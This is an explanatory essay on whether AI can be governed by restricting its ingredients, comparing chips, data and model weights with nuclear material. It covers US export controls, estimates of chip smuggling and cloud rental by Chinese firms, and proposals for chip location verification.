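# Can AI be governed by restriction? Scarce chips and copyable models

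## What makes a thing possible to restrict

One way governments try to govern artificial intelligence (AI) is by restriction, which means keeping certain people from getting the means to build or run an AI system at all. Restriction acts before any harm is done, whereas much of the law imposes a penalty afterwards. In October 2022, for instance, the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. How well such a measure works depends on politics, policing and the thing being restricted. AI needs both warehouses full of machines, which are fairly easy to keep from people, and published formulas, which are almost impossible to restrict.

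### How people make and run a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A fairly short program uses the weights to predict what comes next in a piece of text, and it produces whole answers by repeating this step. To train a model, developers start with random weights, run enormous amounts of text through the model, and have an algorithm adjust the weights slightly so that later predictions are closer to the real text. Further training on human ratings and worked tasks enables the model to answer questions and write code.

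Training a model takes three technical ingredients. Data is the text, images and sound from which the model learns. Algorithms are the layout of the model and the procedure for adjusting it. Compute is processing power and the chips that supply it. Engineers count the compute used to train a model in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Skilled people have to put the three together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

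Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on other chips, which is called inference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, typically occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips. Running one copy takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute in total, because so many people use finished models at once. Compute used after the main training run has probably become more important since that paper was published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from extra computation at the time of use.

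A model is closed if its developer keeps the file on its own or a partner's servers and sells access to the model as a service. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is open-weight. A government that wants to restrict AI can restrict either the physical equipment used to make and run models or the file itself.

### Rivalry, excludability and four other properties

Economists sort goods by two attributes, rivalry and excludability, which Romer (1989) defines in *Endogenous Technological Change*. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry comes from the nature of the good, so no law can change it, whereas excludability depends on both technology and law. A rival good, such as a machine, is excludable because whoever is using it already keeps everyone else from using it. A non-rival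 good, such as the code of a computer program, can be used by any number of people at once, so its owner has to exclude them by some other means, such as copyright or encryption.

Romer was explaining economic growth, which benefits from cheap copying. His central contrast is between a design and a human skill such as the ability to add. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it, while training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, because the skill is tied to a person's body, which can only be in one place. A language model doesn't fit this contrast, because it has skills that used to exist only in people but can be copied like a design.

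His mathematics carries over too. Let $A$ stand for the non-rival inputs to production and $X$ for the rival ones. Then

$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X)$$

which means that a firm can double its output by doubling its factories and workers, while using the same design in both factories. Put the weights in the place of $A$ and the chips in the place of $X$. Serving twice as many users takes roughly twice the chips and no second training run. The costly part, once somebody has paid for it, is free to everyone who holds the file, yet every single use still occupies a rival good. That second half is easy to forget, and it is the reason why control of chips does not lose all its force on the day a file escapes.

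Whoever enforces a restriction also cares about four more practical properties. Detectability is whether an inspector can find the thing or notice its use. Countability (Sastry and colleagues say "quantifiability") is whether the inspector can tell how much of it someone has. Concentration of supply is whether the makers are few enough for a government to deal with all of them. The last is whether anyone can take the thing back after it reaches the wrong hands, which determines how serious a single mistake is.

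### The case for restricting compute

In the best-known argument in this field, Sastry and colleagues apply most of these properties to the ingredients of AI and conclude, in two steps, that compute is the one to govern.

First, compute matters a great deal to what a model can do. By their count, the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Better chips explain only a little of this. The performance that a given sum buys doubled every two to two and a half years, which over thirteen years comes to a factor of somewhere between 37 and 90. Nearly all the rest came from developers spending more on ever larger collections of chips. They did so because it worked: researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error falls as compute, data and model size rise. (The curves describe the error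 in guessing text. They are a much weaker guide to when a model will acquire some particular ability.)

Second, compute is feasible to govern. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and can cut off a hacker after discovering the intrusion. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines, which print the circuits, from the Dutch company ASML. The American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI.

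Data and algorithms are harder to restrict than chips. Once somebody has published them, others can easily copy and reshare them, and removing the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that governments can gain some control over data, even though it is non-rival, often non-excludable and easy to hide on a hard drive. Its proposals include identity checks on customers of data vendors and "canary tokens", unique markers that a data producer plants in dangerous material to reveal its unauthorised use in training. Its strongest argument is scarcity. It cites estimates that developers could exhaust the suitable public data between 2026 and 2032, and scarcity gives whoever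 controls the data influence over developers. But it concedes that models may come to generate their own training data, which a developer could then produce covertly. This looks like a decent case for guarding a few dangerous datasets but a weak one for restricting data in general.

Most product regulation deals with harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to restrict the ingredients of AI. First, one copy of a model runs on so little hardware that regulators cannot hope to find every copy. Second, some harms do not depend on the scale of use. A single user who obtained the design of a new pathogen could pass it on to anybody. As a precedent, they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates precursor chemicals as well as weapons.

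The claim is narrower than it sometimes sounds in debate, because it ranks compute above the other ingredients without establishing that governments should restrict it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that such controls can infringe civil liberties and entrench the powerful. They also note that several of the study's co-authors worked at OpenAI, a leading developer with an interest in the rules, and call the resulting suspicion healthy.

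Detectability also needs more qualification than the other three properties, because a large cluster of chips is much easier to detect than a single chip. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts and could stand in a back room. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs an industrial building and a power contract. Satellite pictures reveal that such a data centre exists, but not what its owner computes there. To learn that, somebody has to get the operator to monitor and report it, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge reduces privacy.

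The table below grades five things on six properties. For chips, data, algorithms and weights, the grades on excludability, detectability, countability and concentration are based on those of Sastry and colleagues, adjusted for size and publication. The uranium row and the other two columns extend their scheme. All the grades are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Rival? | Excludable | Detectable | Countable | Supply concentrated | Can anyone take it back? |
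|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes | High | High | High, within measurement error | Medium | Yes, if found |
| Advanced chip | Yes | High | High in large clusters, low singly | High | High | Yes, if found |
| Training dataset | No | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | No, once shared |
| Published algorithm | No | Low | Low | Medium | Low | No |
| Weights file | No | Medium | Low | Low | High for new frontier models, low for copies of a released one | No, once copied |

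The "medium" for the excludability of weights leaves out more than any other entry because it averages two opposite situations. A weights file is highly excludable on a well-guarded server and not excludable at all once anyone may download it. Hardly any real file falls in between, and a file can go from guarded to public in an afternoon.

### Missing uranium and copied files

People who want to restrict AI often cite nuclear material as a precedent, because governments have controlled it for decades with fair success. Sastry and colleagues develop the analogy at length. Both technologies start from an expensive physical input, go through a slow and costly process, and produce something with peaceful and harmful uses. Strictly, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The products are enriched uranium and a weights file,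 and they differ in ways that weaken the analogy.

Nuclear inspectors rely on bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, divides the places that hold nuclear material into accounting areas and has the operator of each close the books at intervals. The central quantity is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

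The bracket is the amount that should be there according to the records, and the last term is the amount people measure. Where the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Where a plant handles powders, liquids or gases, small discrepancies are normal because measurements are imperfect. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, a 1% uncertainty is 8 kg, so one bomb's worth falls within the ordinary error of measurement. The IAEA lists hiding a theft in that margin among the known methods of concealment.

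Chips would be easier to account for in this respect. They are countable and have serial numbers, so the records should match the inventory exactly. An inspector would still have to watch for other tricks on the agency's list, such as dummy items in place of missing ones, or items borrowed from another site for the visit. Chips are also harder to catch in transit, since they give off no radiation for port detectors to pick up.

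The equation can't detect the copying of a weights file. If a thief copies the developer's master file, the developer still has the original, unchanged, at the end of the period, so the material unaccounted for is zero no matter how many times this happens. The method works on uranium because uranium is rival, meaning that the owner no longer has what a thief takes, and the owner can measure that loss. The developer has to learn of the theft in some other way, from records of network traffic or an informant, or from the copy turning up in public. Counting the copies wouldn't help much either, because a developer with many customers runs many legitimate copies at once.

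Inspectors can keep count of physical goods only if they are let in. Iran stopped letting them into its main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. In November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Nobody has shown that Iran moved it. The Times of Israel, in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying in June that the "widespread impression" was that it had stayed where it was, near a plant at Isfahan. The episode is a warning for anybody who hopes to govern chips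 by counting them in a country that doesn't cooperate. Still, there is a definite amount of uranium, so inspectors who regain access can look for it and resume the count. A file that has spread to unknown computers has no fixed number of copies, so inspectors could not know whether they had found them all.

Although weights are easier to copy than uranium, a developer can in practice exclude people from using a closed model by keeping it on guarded servers. Customers send questions and receive answers without ever holding the weights, and the developer can cut any of them off. This control is valuable while it lasts, but it fails all at once. Unlike someone who steals part of a uranium stockpile, a thief who takes one copy of the file has everything the developer had, except the chips to run it at the same scale.

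The most reassuring lesson of nuclear history doesn't transfer to AI either. Information about weapon design has leaked repeatedly, but Sastry and colleagues note that it has often been insufficient for building a weapon, because the builder still needs enriched material. Model weights are also information, but they are the product of an expensive training run, which somebody with moderate expertise can skip by downloading them. Weights are therefore comparable to the enriched material, except that they can be copied as easily as a weapon design.

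The two physical goods also age differently. Uranium-235 will be as usable in a century as it is today, while a chip eventually wears out and, well before that, falls behind newer ones. A restricted buyer who wants to stay near the frontier must therefore keep buying chips, which gives the restricting government repeated chances to refuse. However, an outdated chip can still do whatever it did when it was new until it wears out.

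### The question in exact form

"Can governments restrict AI?" is too loose a question to have an answer, because the properties above give different verdicts for different cases.

The kind of restriction matters because a duty to report large purchases of chips is much easier to enforce than a ban on owning them. The target matters for the reasons in the table, and also because some capable systems need little compute. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A compute limit low enough to cover such a model would also cover many harmless ones.

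A private person cannot build a chip factory, but a large state may manage it with enough years and money, and refusing to sell it chips gives it a reason to try. Rules about information, by contrast, may bind law-abiding and domestic developers while foreign and criminal ones carry on, as Sastry and colleagues worry.

Debates about restricting AI most often leave out how long a restriction will work. Reaching any given level of ability takes less compute as methods and chips improve, so restricting compute affects when people get a capability much more than whether they ever get it. Heim and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on the aim. Chip controls can keep a competitor behind the frontier for as long as more compute keeps producing better models. But if the aim is to keep everyone from getting one fixed capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw,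 the same controls weaken every year. Any proposal to restrict AI therefore has to specify the type of restriction, what it applies to, whom it is meant to stop, and for how long.

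## How restricting chips works and where it leaks

The US export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to restrict a physical ingredient of AI. They work mostly through licences. A company needs the US government's permission to sell certain chips, or certain machines for making chips, to a Chinese buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, has described the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them, which requires controls at different stages of the supply chain.

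### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The chip supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon, especially ASML's. They are the easiest goods in the chain to restrict because so few companies make them and they need maintenance after the sale. ASML is Dutch, but the US Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology. A bill called the MATCH Act would go further and restrict sales to China of advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography systems, which are older than ASML's best machines. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the bill would also apply controls to companies, not just individual factories, so that a Chinese manufacturer could not buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to a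 more advanced one.

The machines go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's. The government's main worry is that a restricted designer will order through a front company, so it makes the foundry check who the designer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out these checks for foundries and for the packaging companies that turn finished silicon into usable chips. Under a stricter rule from November 2026, foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has approved or authorised status. The rule also burdens friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot get authorised status and face immediate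 disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* records that BIS added controls on this memory in December 2024. Access to the memory matters a great deal for how many AI chips China can make itself.

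Then a server maker assembles the chips into servers, usually eight at a time, and sells them to a data centre. This is the first stage at which the seller deals with the final user, or somebody claiming to be. BIS can require a licence based on the destination and where the buyer is headquartered, and it can send an officer to check that the servers are at the location given in the paperwork. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 export control officers were conducting such checks overseas (Mangalorean, *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*).

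Chips get harder to control as they move along the supply chain. A government that wants to limit their manufacture deals with a handful of companies, but to limit their use it has to keep track of many buyers in many countries.

### What 29,000 chips look like from outside

A worked example shows how visible a large training run is. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, on chips that each deliver 4×10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. (This is about 40% of an H100's peak speed at a precision common in training. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data.) A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs

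$$\frac{10^{26}}{(4\times10^{14})\times(8.64\times10^{6})}\approx 29{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 20 megawatts. The complete eight-chip servers, at the 10 kilowatts each given earlier, draw about 36 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes. The developer needs a grid connection, a large building and about 3,600 servers from one of the few companies able to supply them, and other parties will have records of each.

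Eight chips in a basement draw about as much power as a large electric heating system, and neither a utility company nor someone checking satellite images would notice anything odd. At the same speed per chip, they would need about 990 years to finish the run.

Those eight chips could still do harm. In a year they could perform about 10²³ operations, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2, and they could run many trained models from the first day.

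### Smuggling

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, a compute policy researcher, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The company may no longer exist by the time anyone asks about the chips.

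In the largest case so far, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert an American manufacturer's servers to China. Press reports identify the manufacturer as Supermicro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors, and later used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto replicas before a government inspection. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the smugglers used the dummy-item trick from the nuclear inspectors' list, and serial numbers printed on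 stickers are less reliable than they seem.

Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

Court cases give only a lower bound on smuggling, and a shaky one. The most careful public attempt at a total is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as several H100s, and it estimates the total in two ways.

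Epoch's export-side estimate starts with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has the larger effect on the result. Epoch's central guess is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

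From the Chinese side, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers that journalists have found by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so some dealers advertise openly. Epoch's combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overlap between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but both rely on press investigations, and neither can directly measure what reporters and police have missed.

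An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, inspired Epoch's method. The summary in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has the highest estimate, at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China.

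| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as tabulated by Epoch AI | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as tabulated by Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |
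| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, no chip count given | Not given |

The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to compare with the others because it is in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts it into 1.5 million chips at 1,000 watts each, or 2.1 million at 700 watts. But if the figure covers power for whole servers, at 1,250 watts per H100, the total falls to 1.2 million, which is within Epoch's range.

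Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling, but they don't establish how much there is. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, but large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, searched public records for individual shipments and could document only about $13.4 million worth passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Most smuggling evidently doesn't show up clearly in public records.

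If Epoch's median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China. Losing them would be a substantial setback for the country, but not a crippling one.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China by renting them in another country and sending its work over the internet. In HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a repost of an AFP report, the investor Stephen Wu gives the example of a customer in Shenzhen logging in to Nvidia chips that sit legally in Johor, Malaysia.

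According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had advised that providing remote computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The practice grew large, and in January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

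Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a bound on what might be available to rent, not an estimate of actual use. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, so renting may well be the bigger leak.

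BIS moved to close the remote-access gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

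In the worked example, 750 chips could perform about 2.6×10²⁴ operations in 100 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows modest training runs but rules out frontier ones. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get permission if it later starts renting them out above the limit. An exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide it counts as a warning sign. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with exceptions for certain US-related companies.

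The rule already has two apparent weaknesses. First, a company could challenge its legal basis in court by pointing out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access. WilmerHale treats that request as a sign that BIS thought its existing powers insufficient. Second, the rule counts separate data centres together only if they operate as a single pool, and inference, or serving a finished model, doesn't need a single pool because each user's question occupies only a few chips. On its face, the rule would let a company rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them.

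Still, renting is a much better leak than smuggling for the restricting government. Unlike smuggled chips, rented chips stay in a known building, and the operator can see who pays for them and can end the contract.

### Chips made in China

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's. American licensing cannot control these chips once they are made, but output is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by compute, and suggests the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

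Huawei's share falls in Epoch AI's projection because Nvidia grows faster, so Huawei's production can still rise. Epoch estimates that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, so a manufacturer that doubles its output every year loses share. Huawei plans much better chips, and according to the AFP report it has brought the next one forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

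Limits on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while limits on lithography machines and memory stop Huawei from making enough to meet that demand. If the limits on machines and memory failed, the limits on finished chips would mostly have created a competitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the restrictions are already fuelling the rise of Chinese alternatives. He has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but it is plausible in the long run, although the output figures show little sign of it yet.

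### Sales that Washington permits

The United States has repeatedly allowed Chinese companies to buy chips somewhat worse than the best. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them versions that Nvidia had slowed down to stay under US export limits. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip that year.

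The most important recent case is the H200, a full-strength chip two generations behind Nvidia's best in 2026. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.

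*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped, this time because Beijing was holding back purchases. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government wanted to keep investment focused on its own industry, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. At the roughly $25,000 per H100 that Epoch's list of smuggling cases implies, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, a small part of what Washington had approved. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved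 H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

Something similar had happened in 2025 with the H20, one of the slowed-down versions. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April and relented in July, but the Chinese government then told companies to stop buying it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, Nvidia could not deliver about 700,000 chips it had promised to Chinese customers.

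These episodes make the controls harder to judge, because part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was its own government's choice. Beijing may be accepting a real shortage now in exchange for independence later, though critics can argue that a country that turns away hundreds of thousands of good chips cannot be desperate for compute. Chinese companies seem less willing to wait than their government, given what they pay for chips on the black market.

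### Training across many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among many small sites, but slow connections between the sites make this difficult. During training, each chip works on a different batch of text, and the chips must keep combining their adjustments to the weights so that they all continue from the same model. Inside a data centre they do this over extremely fast cables. Over the ordinary internet, they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Decentralised methods reduce the waiting by having each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges a compressed summary of its changes, though this makes training less efficient.

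Training a model across distant sites works at a modest scale. In late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on about a trillion word fragments, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment, this took about 6×10²² operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the 10²⁶ run above. INTELLECT-1 is two years old, so it is better evidence that the method works than of how far anybody could take it now.

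Decentralisation would help hide a training run's power use, but not its demand for chips. Splitting the 10²⁶ run into basements of eight chips would still take 29,000 chips, bought or rented, across about 3,600 basements, and more if the method wasted compute. A government that counts chips at the point of sale would be as likely to notice the run as before, but one that relies on satellite pictures and power bills would almost certainly miss it. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of linked data centres, but someone has to discover the links first.

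For a state or a large company, spreading a training run over a few medium-sized data centres is more practical than using thousands of basements. It needs far fewer connections, and each site can pass for an ordinary commercial facility.

### Making chips report where they are

The main proposed remedy for smuggling is location verification, which would let a manufacturer or government check remotely that a chip is still in the country it was sold to. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which proves its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took.

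The method works because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the message and the answer together travelled at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who has moved the chip can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. A decoy computer in Malaysia would not help either, unless the smuggler had extracted the chip's secret key.

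Such a check would have made the alleged warehouse trick much harder, since a replica server can carry a genuine sticker but cannot sign a message. It has limits, however. A slow answer may only mean a congested network, so a failed test is a reason to inspect rather than proof of a crime. A chip that its owner disconnects from the internet gives no answer at all, and the authorities would have to decide how long a silence to tolerate. And the method does nothing about rented chips, which are exactly where they are supposed to be. (Chips that refuse to work in the wrong place are a more drastic idea, with consequences for every owner of a computer.)

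The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, in a form that allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The defence bill was not yet law, but the odds are good because it has passed every year for half a century. The same package includes the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The MATCH Act has been softened so that ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban. The AI Overwatch Act would block for at least 18 months any sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation,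 which is one step better than the H200.

At the end of November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its tracking software. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But the company was able to introduce this requirement by itself, about a month after a political scandal broke over its dealings with a suspected smuggler, so the requirement was presumably feasible all along.

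Paying informers is a cheaper remedy. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Large smuggling schemes need brokers, warehouse staff and accountants, any of whom could report the scheme. Paying them to do so seems at least as promising as hiring a few more inspectors.

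### What the controls have achieved

Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers are still releasing models that trail the American frontier by months. Critics take this as proof that the controls failed. They are right if the purpose was to stop China from having highly capable AI. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Controls that leak this much cannot stop China from training a good model, though they may have other effects.

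Defenders of chip restrictions argue that the test should be a country's total compute, not its best model. Developers need chips to run experiments, train the final model, and serve it to users. A country that is short of chips can still put them into one impressive training run, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers. Comparing the best models on each side doesn't reveal this shortage. The gap in total compute is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

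It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that under perfect controls, with no chips exported or smuggled to China, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. It also reports that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. This fits the claim by defenders of the controls that foreign chips are hard to replace, but it also shows that Chinese developers could get them.

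Prices are better evidence because they show how much buyers will pay for another chip. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within months. Companies wouldn't pay such premiums if they had enough chips, so it is hard to argue that the controls do nothing. But even a real shortage can have little effect on the quality of the best models.

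Telling the two readings apart would require looking at how Chinese developers use their chips. If the defenders are right, these developers should be running fewer large experiments than their American rivals, limiting how much customers can use their best models, and releasing follow-up versions more slowly. They should also fall further behind as frontier runs get larger, unless they compensate with better methods or distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model). If the critics are right, the lag should stay about the same even as the gap in chips widens, and Chinese companies should be able to serve many users at low prices without rationing. Revenue is a poor test because low prices or weak demand could explain low revenue as easily as a lack of chips could. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

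All of these comparisons depend on how much compute Chinese developers have, which is nearly impossible to know because some of it is rented. Epoch's figures imply roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. Renting another 670,000 would still leave Chinese developers far behind the Americans, but renting several million would mostly eliminate the shortage. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies identify their customers.

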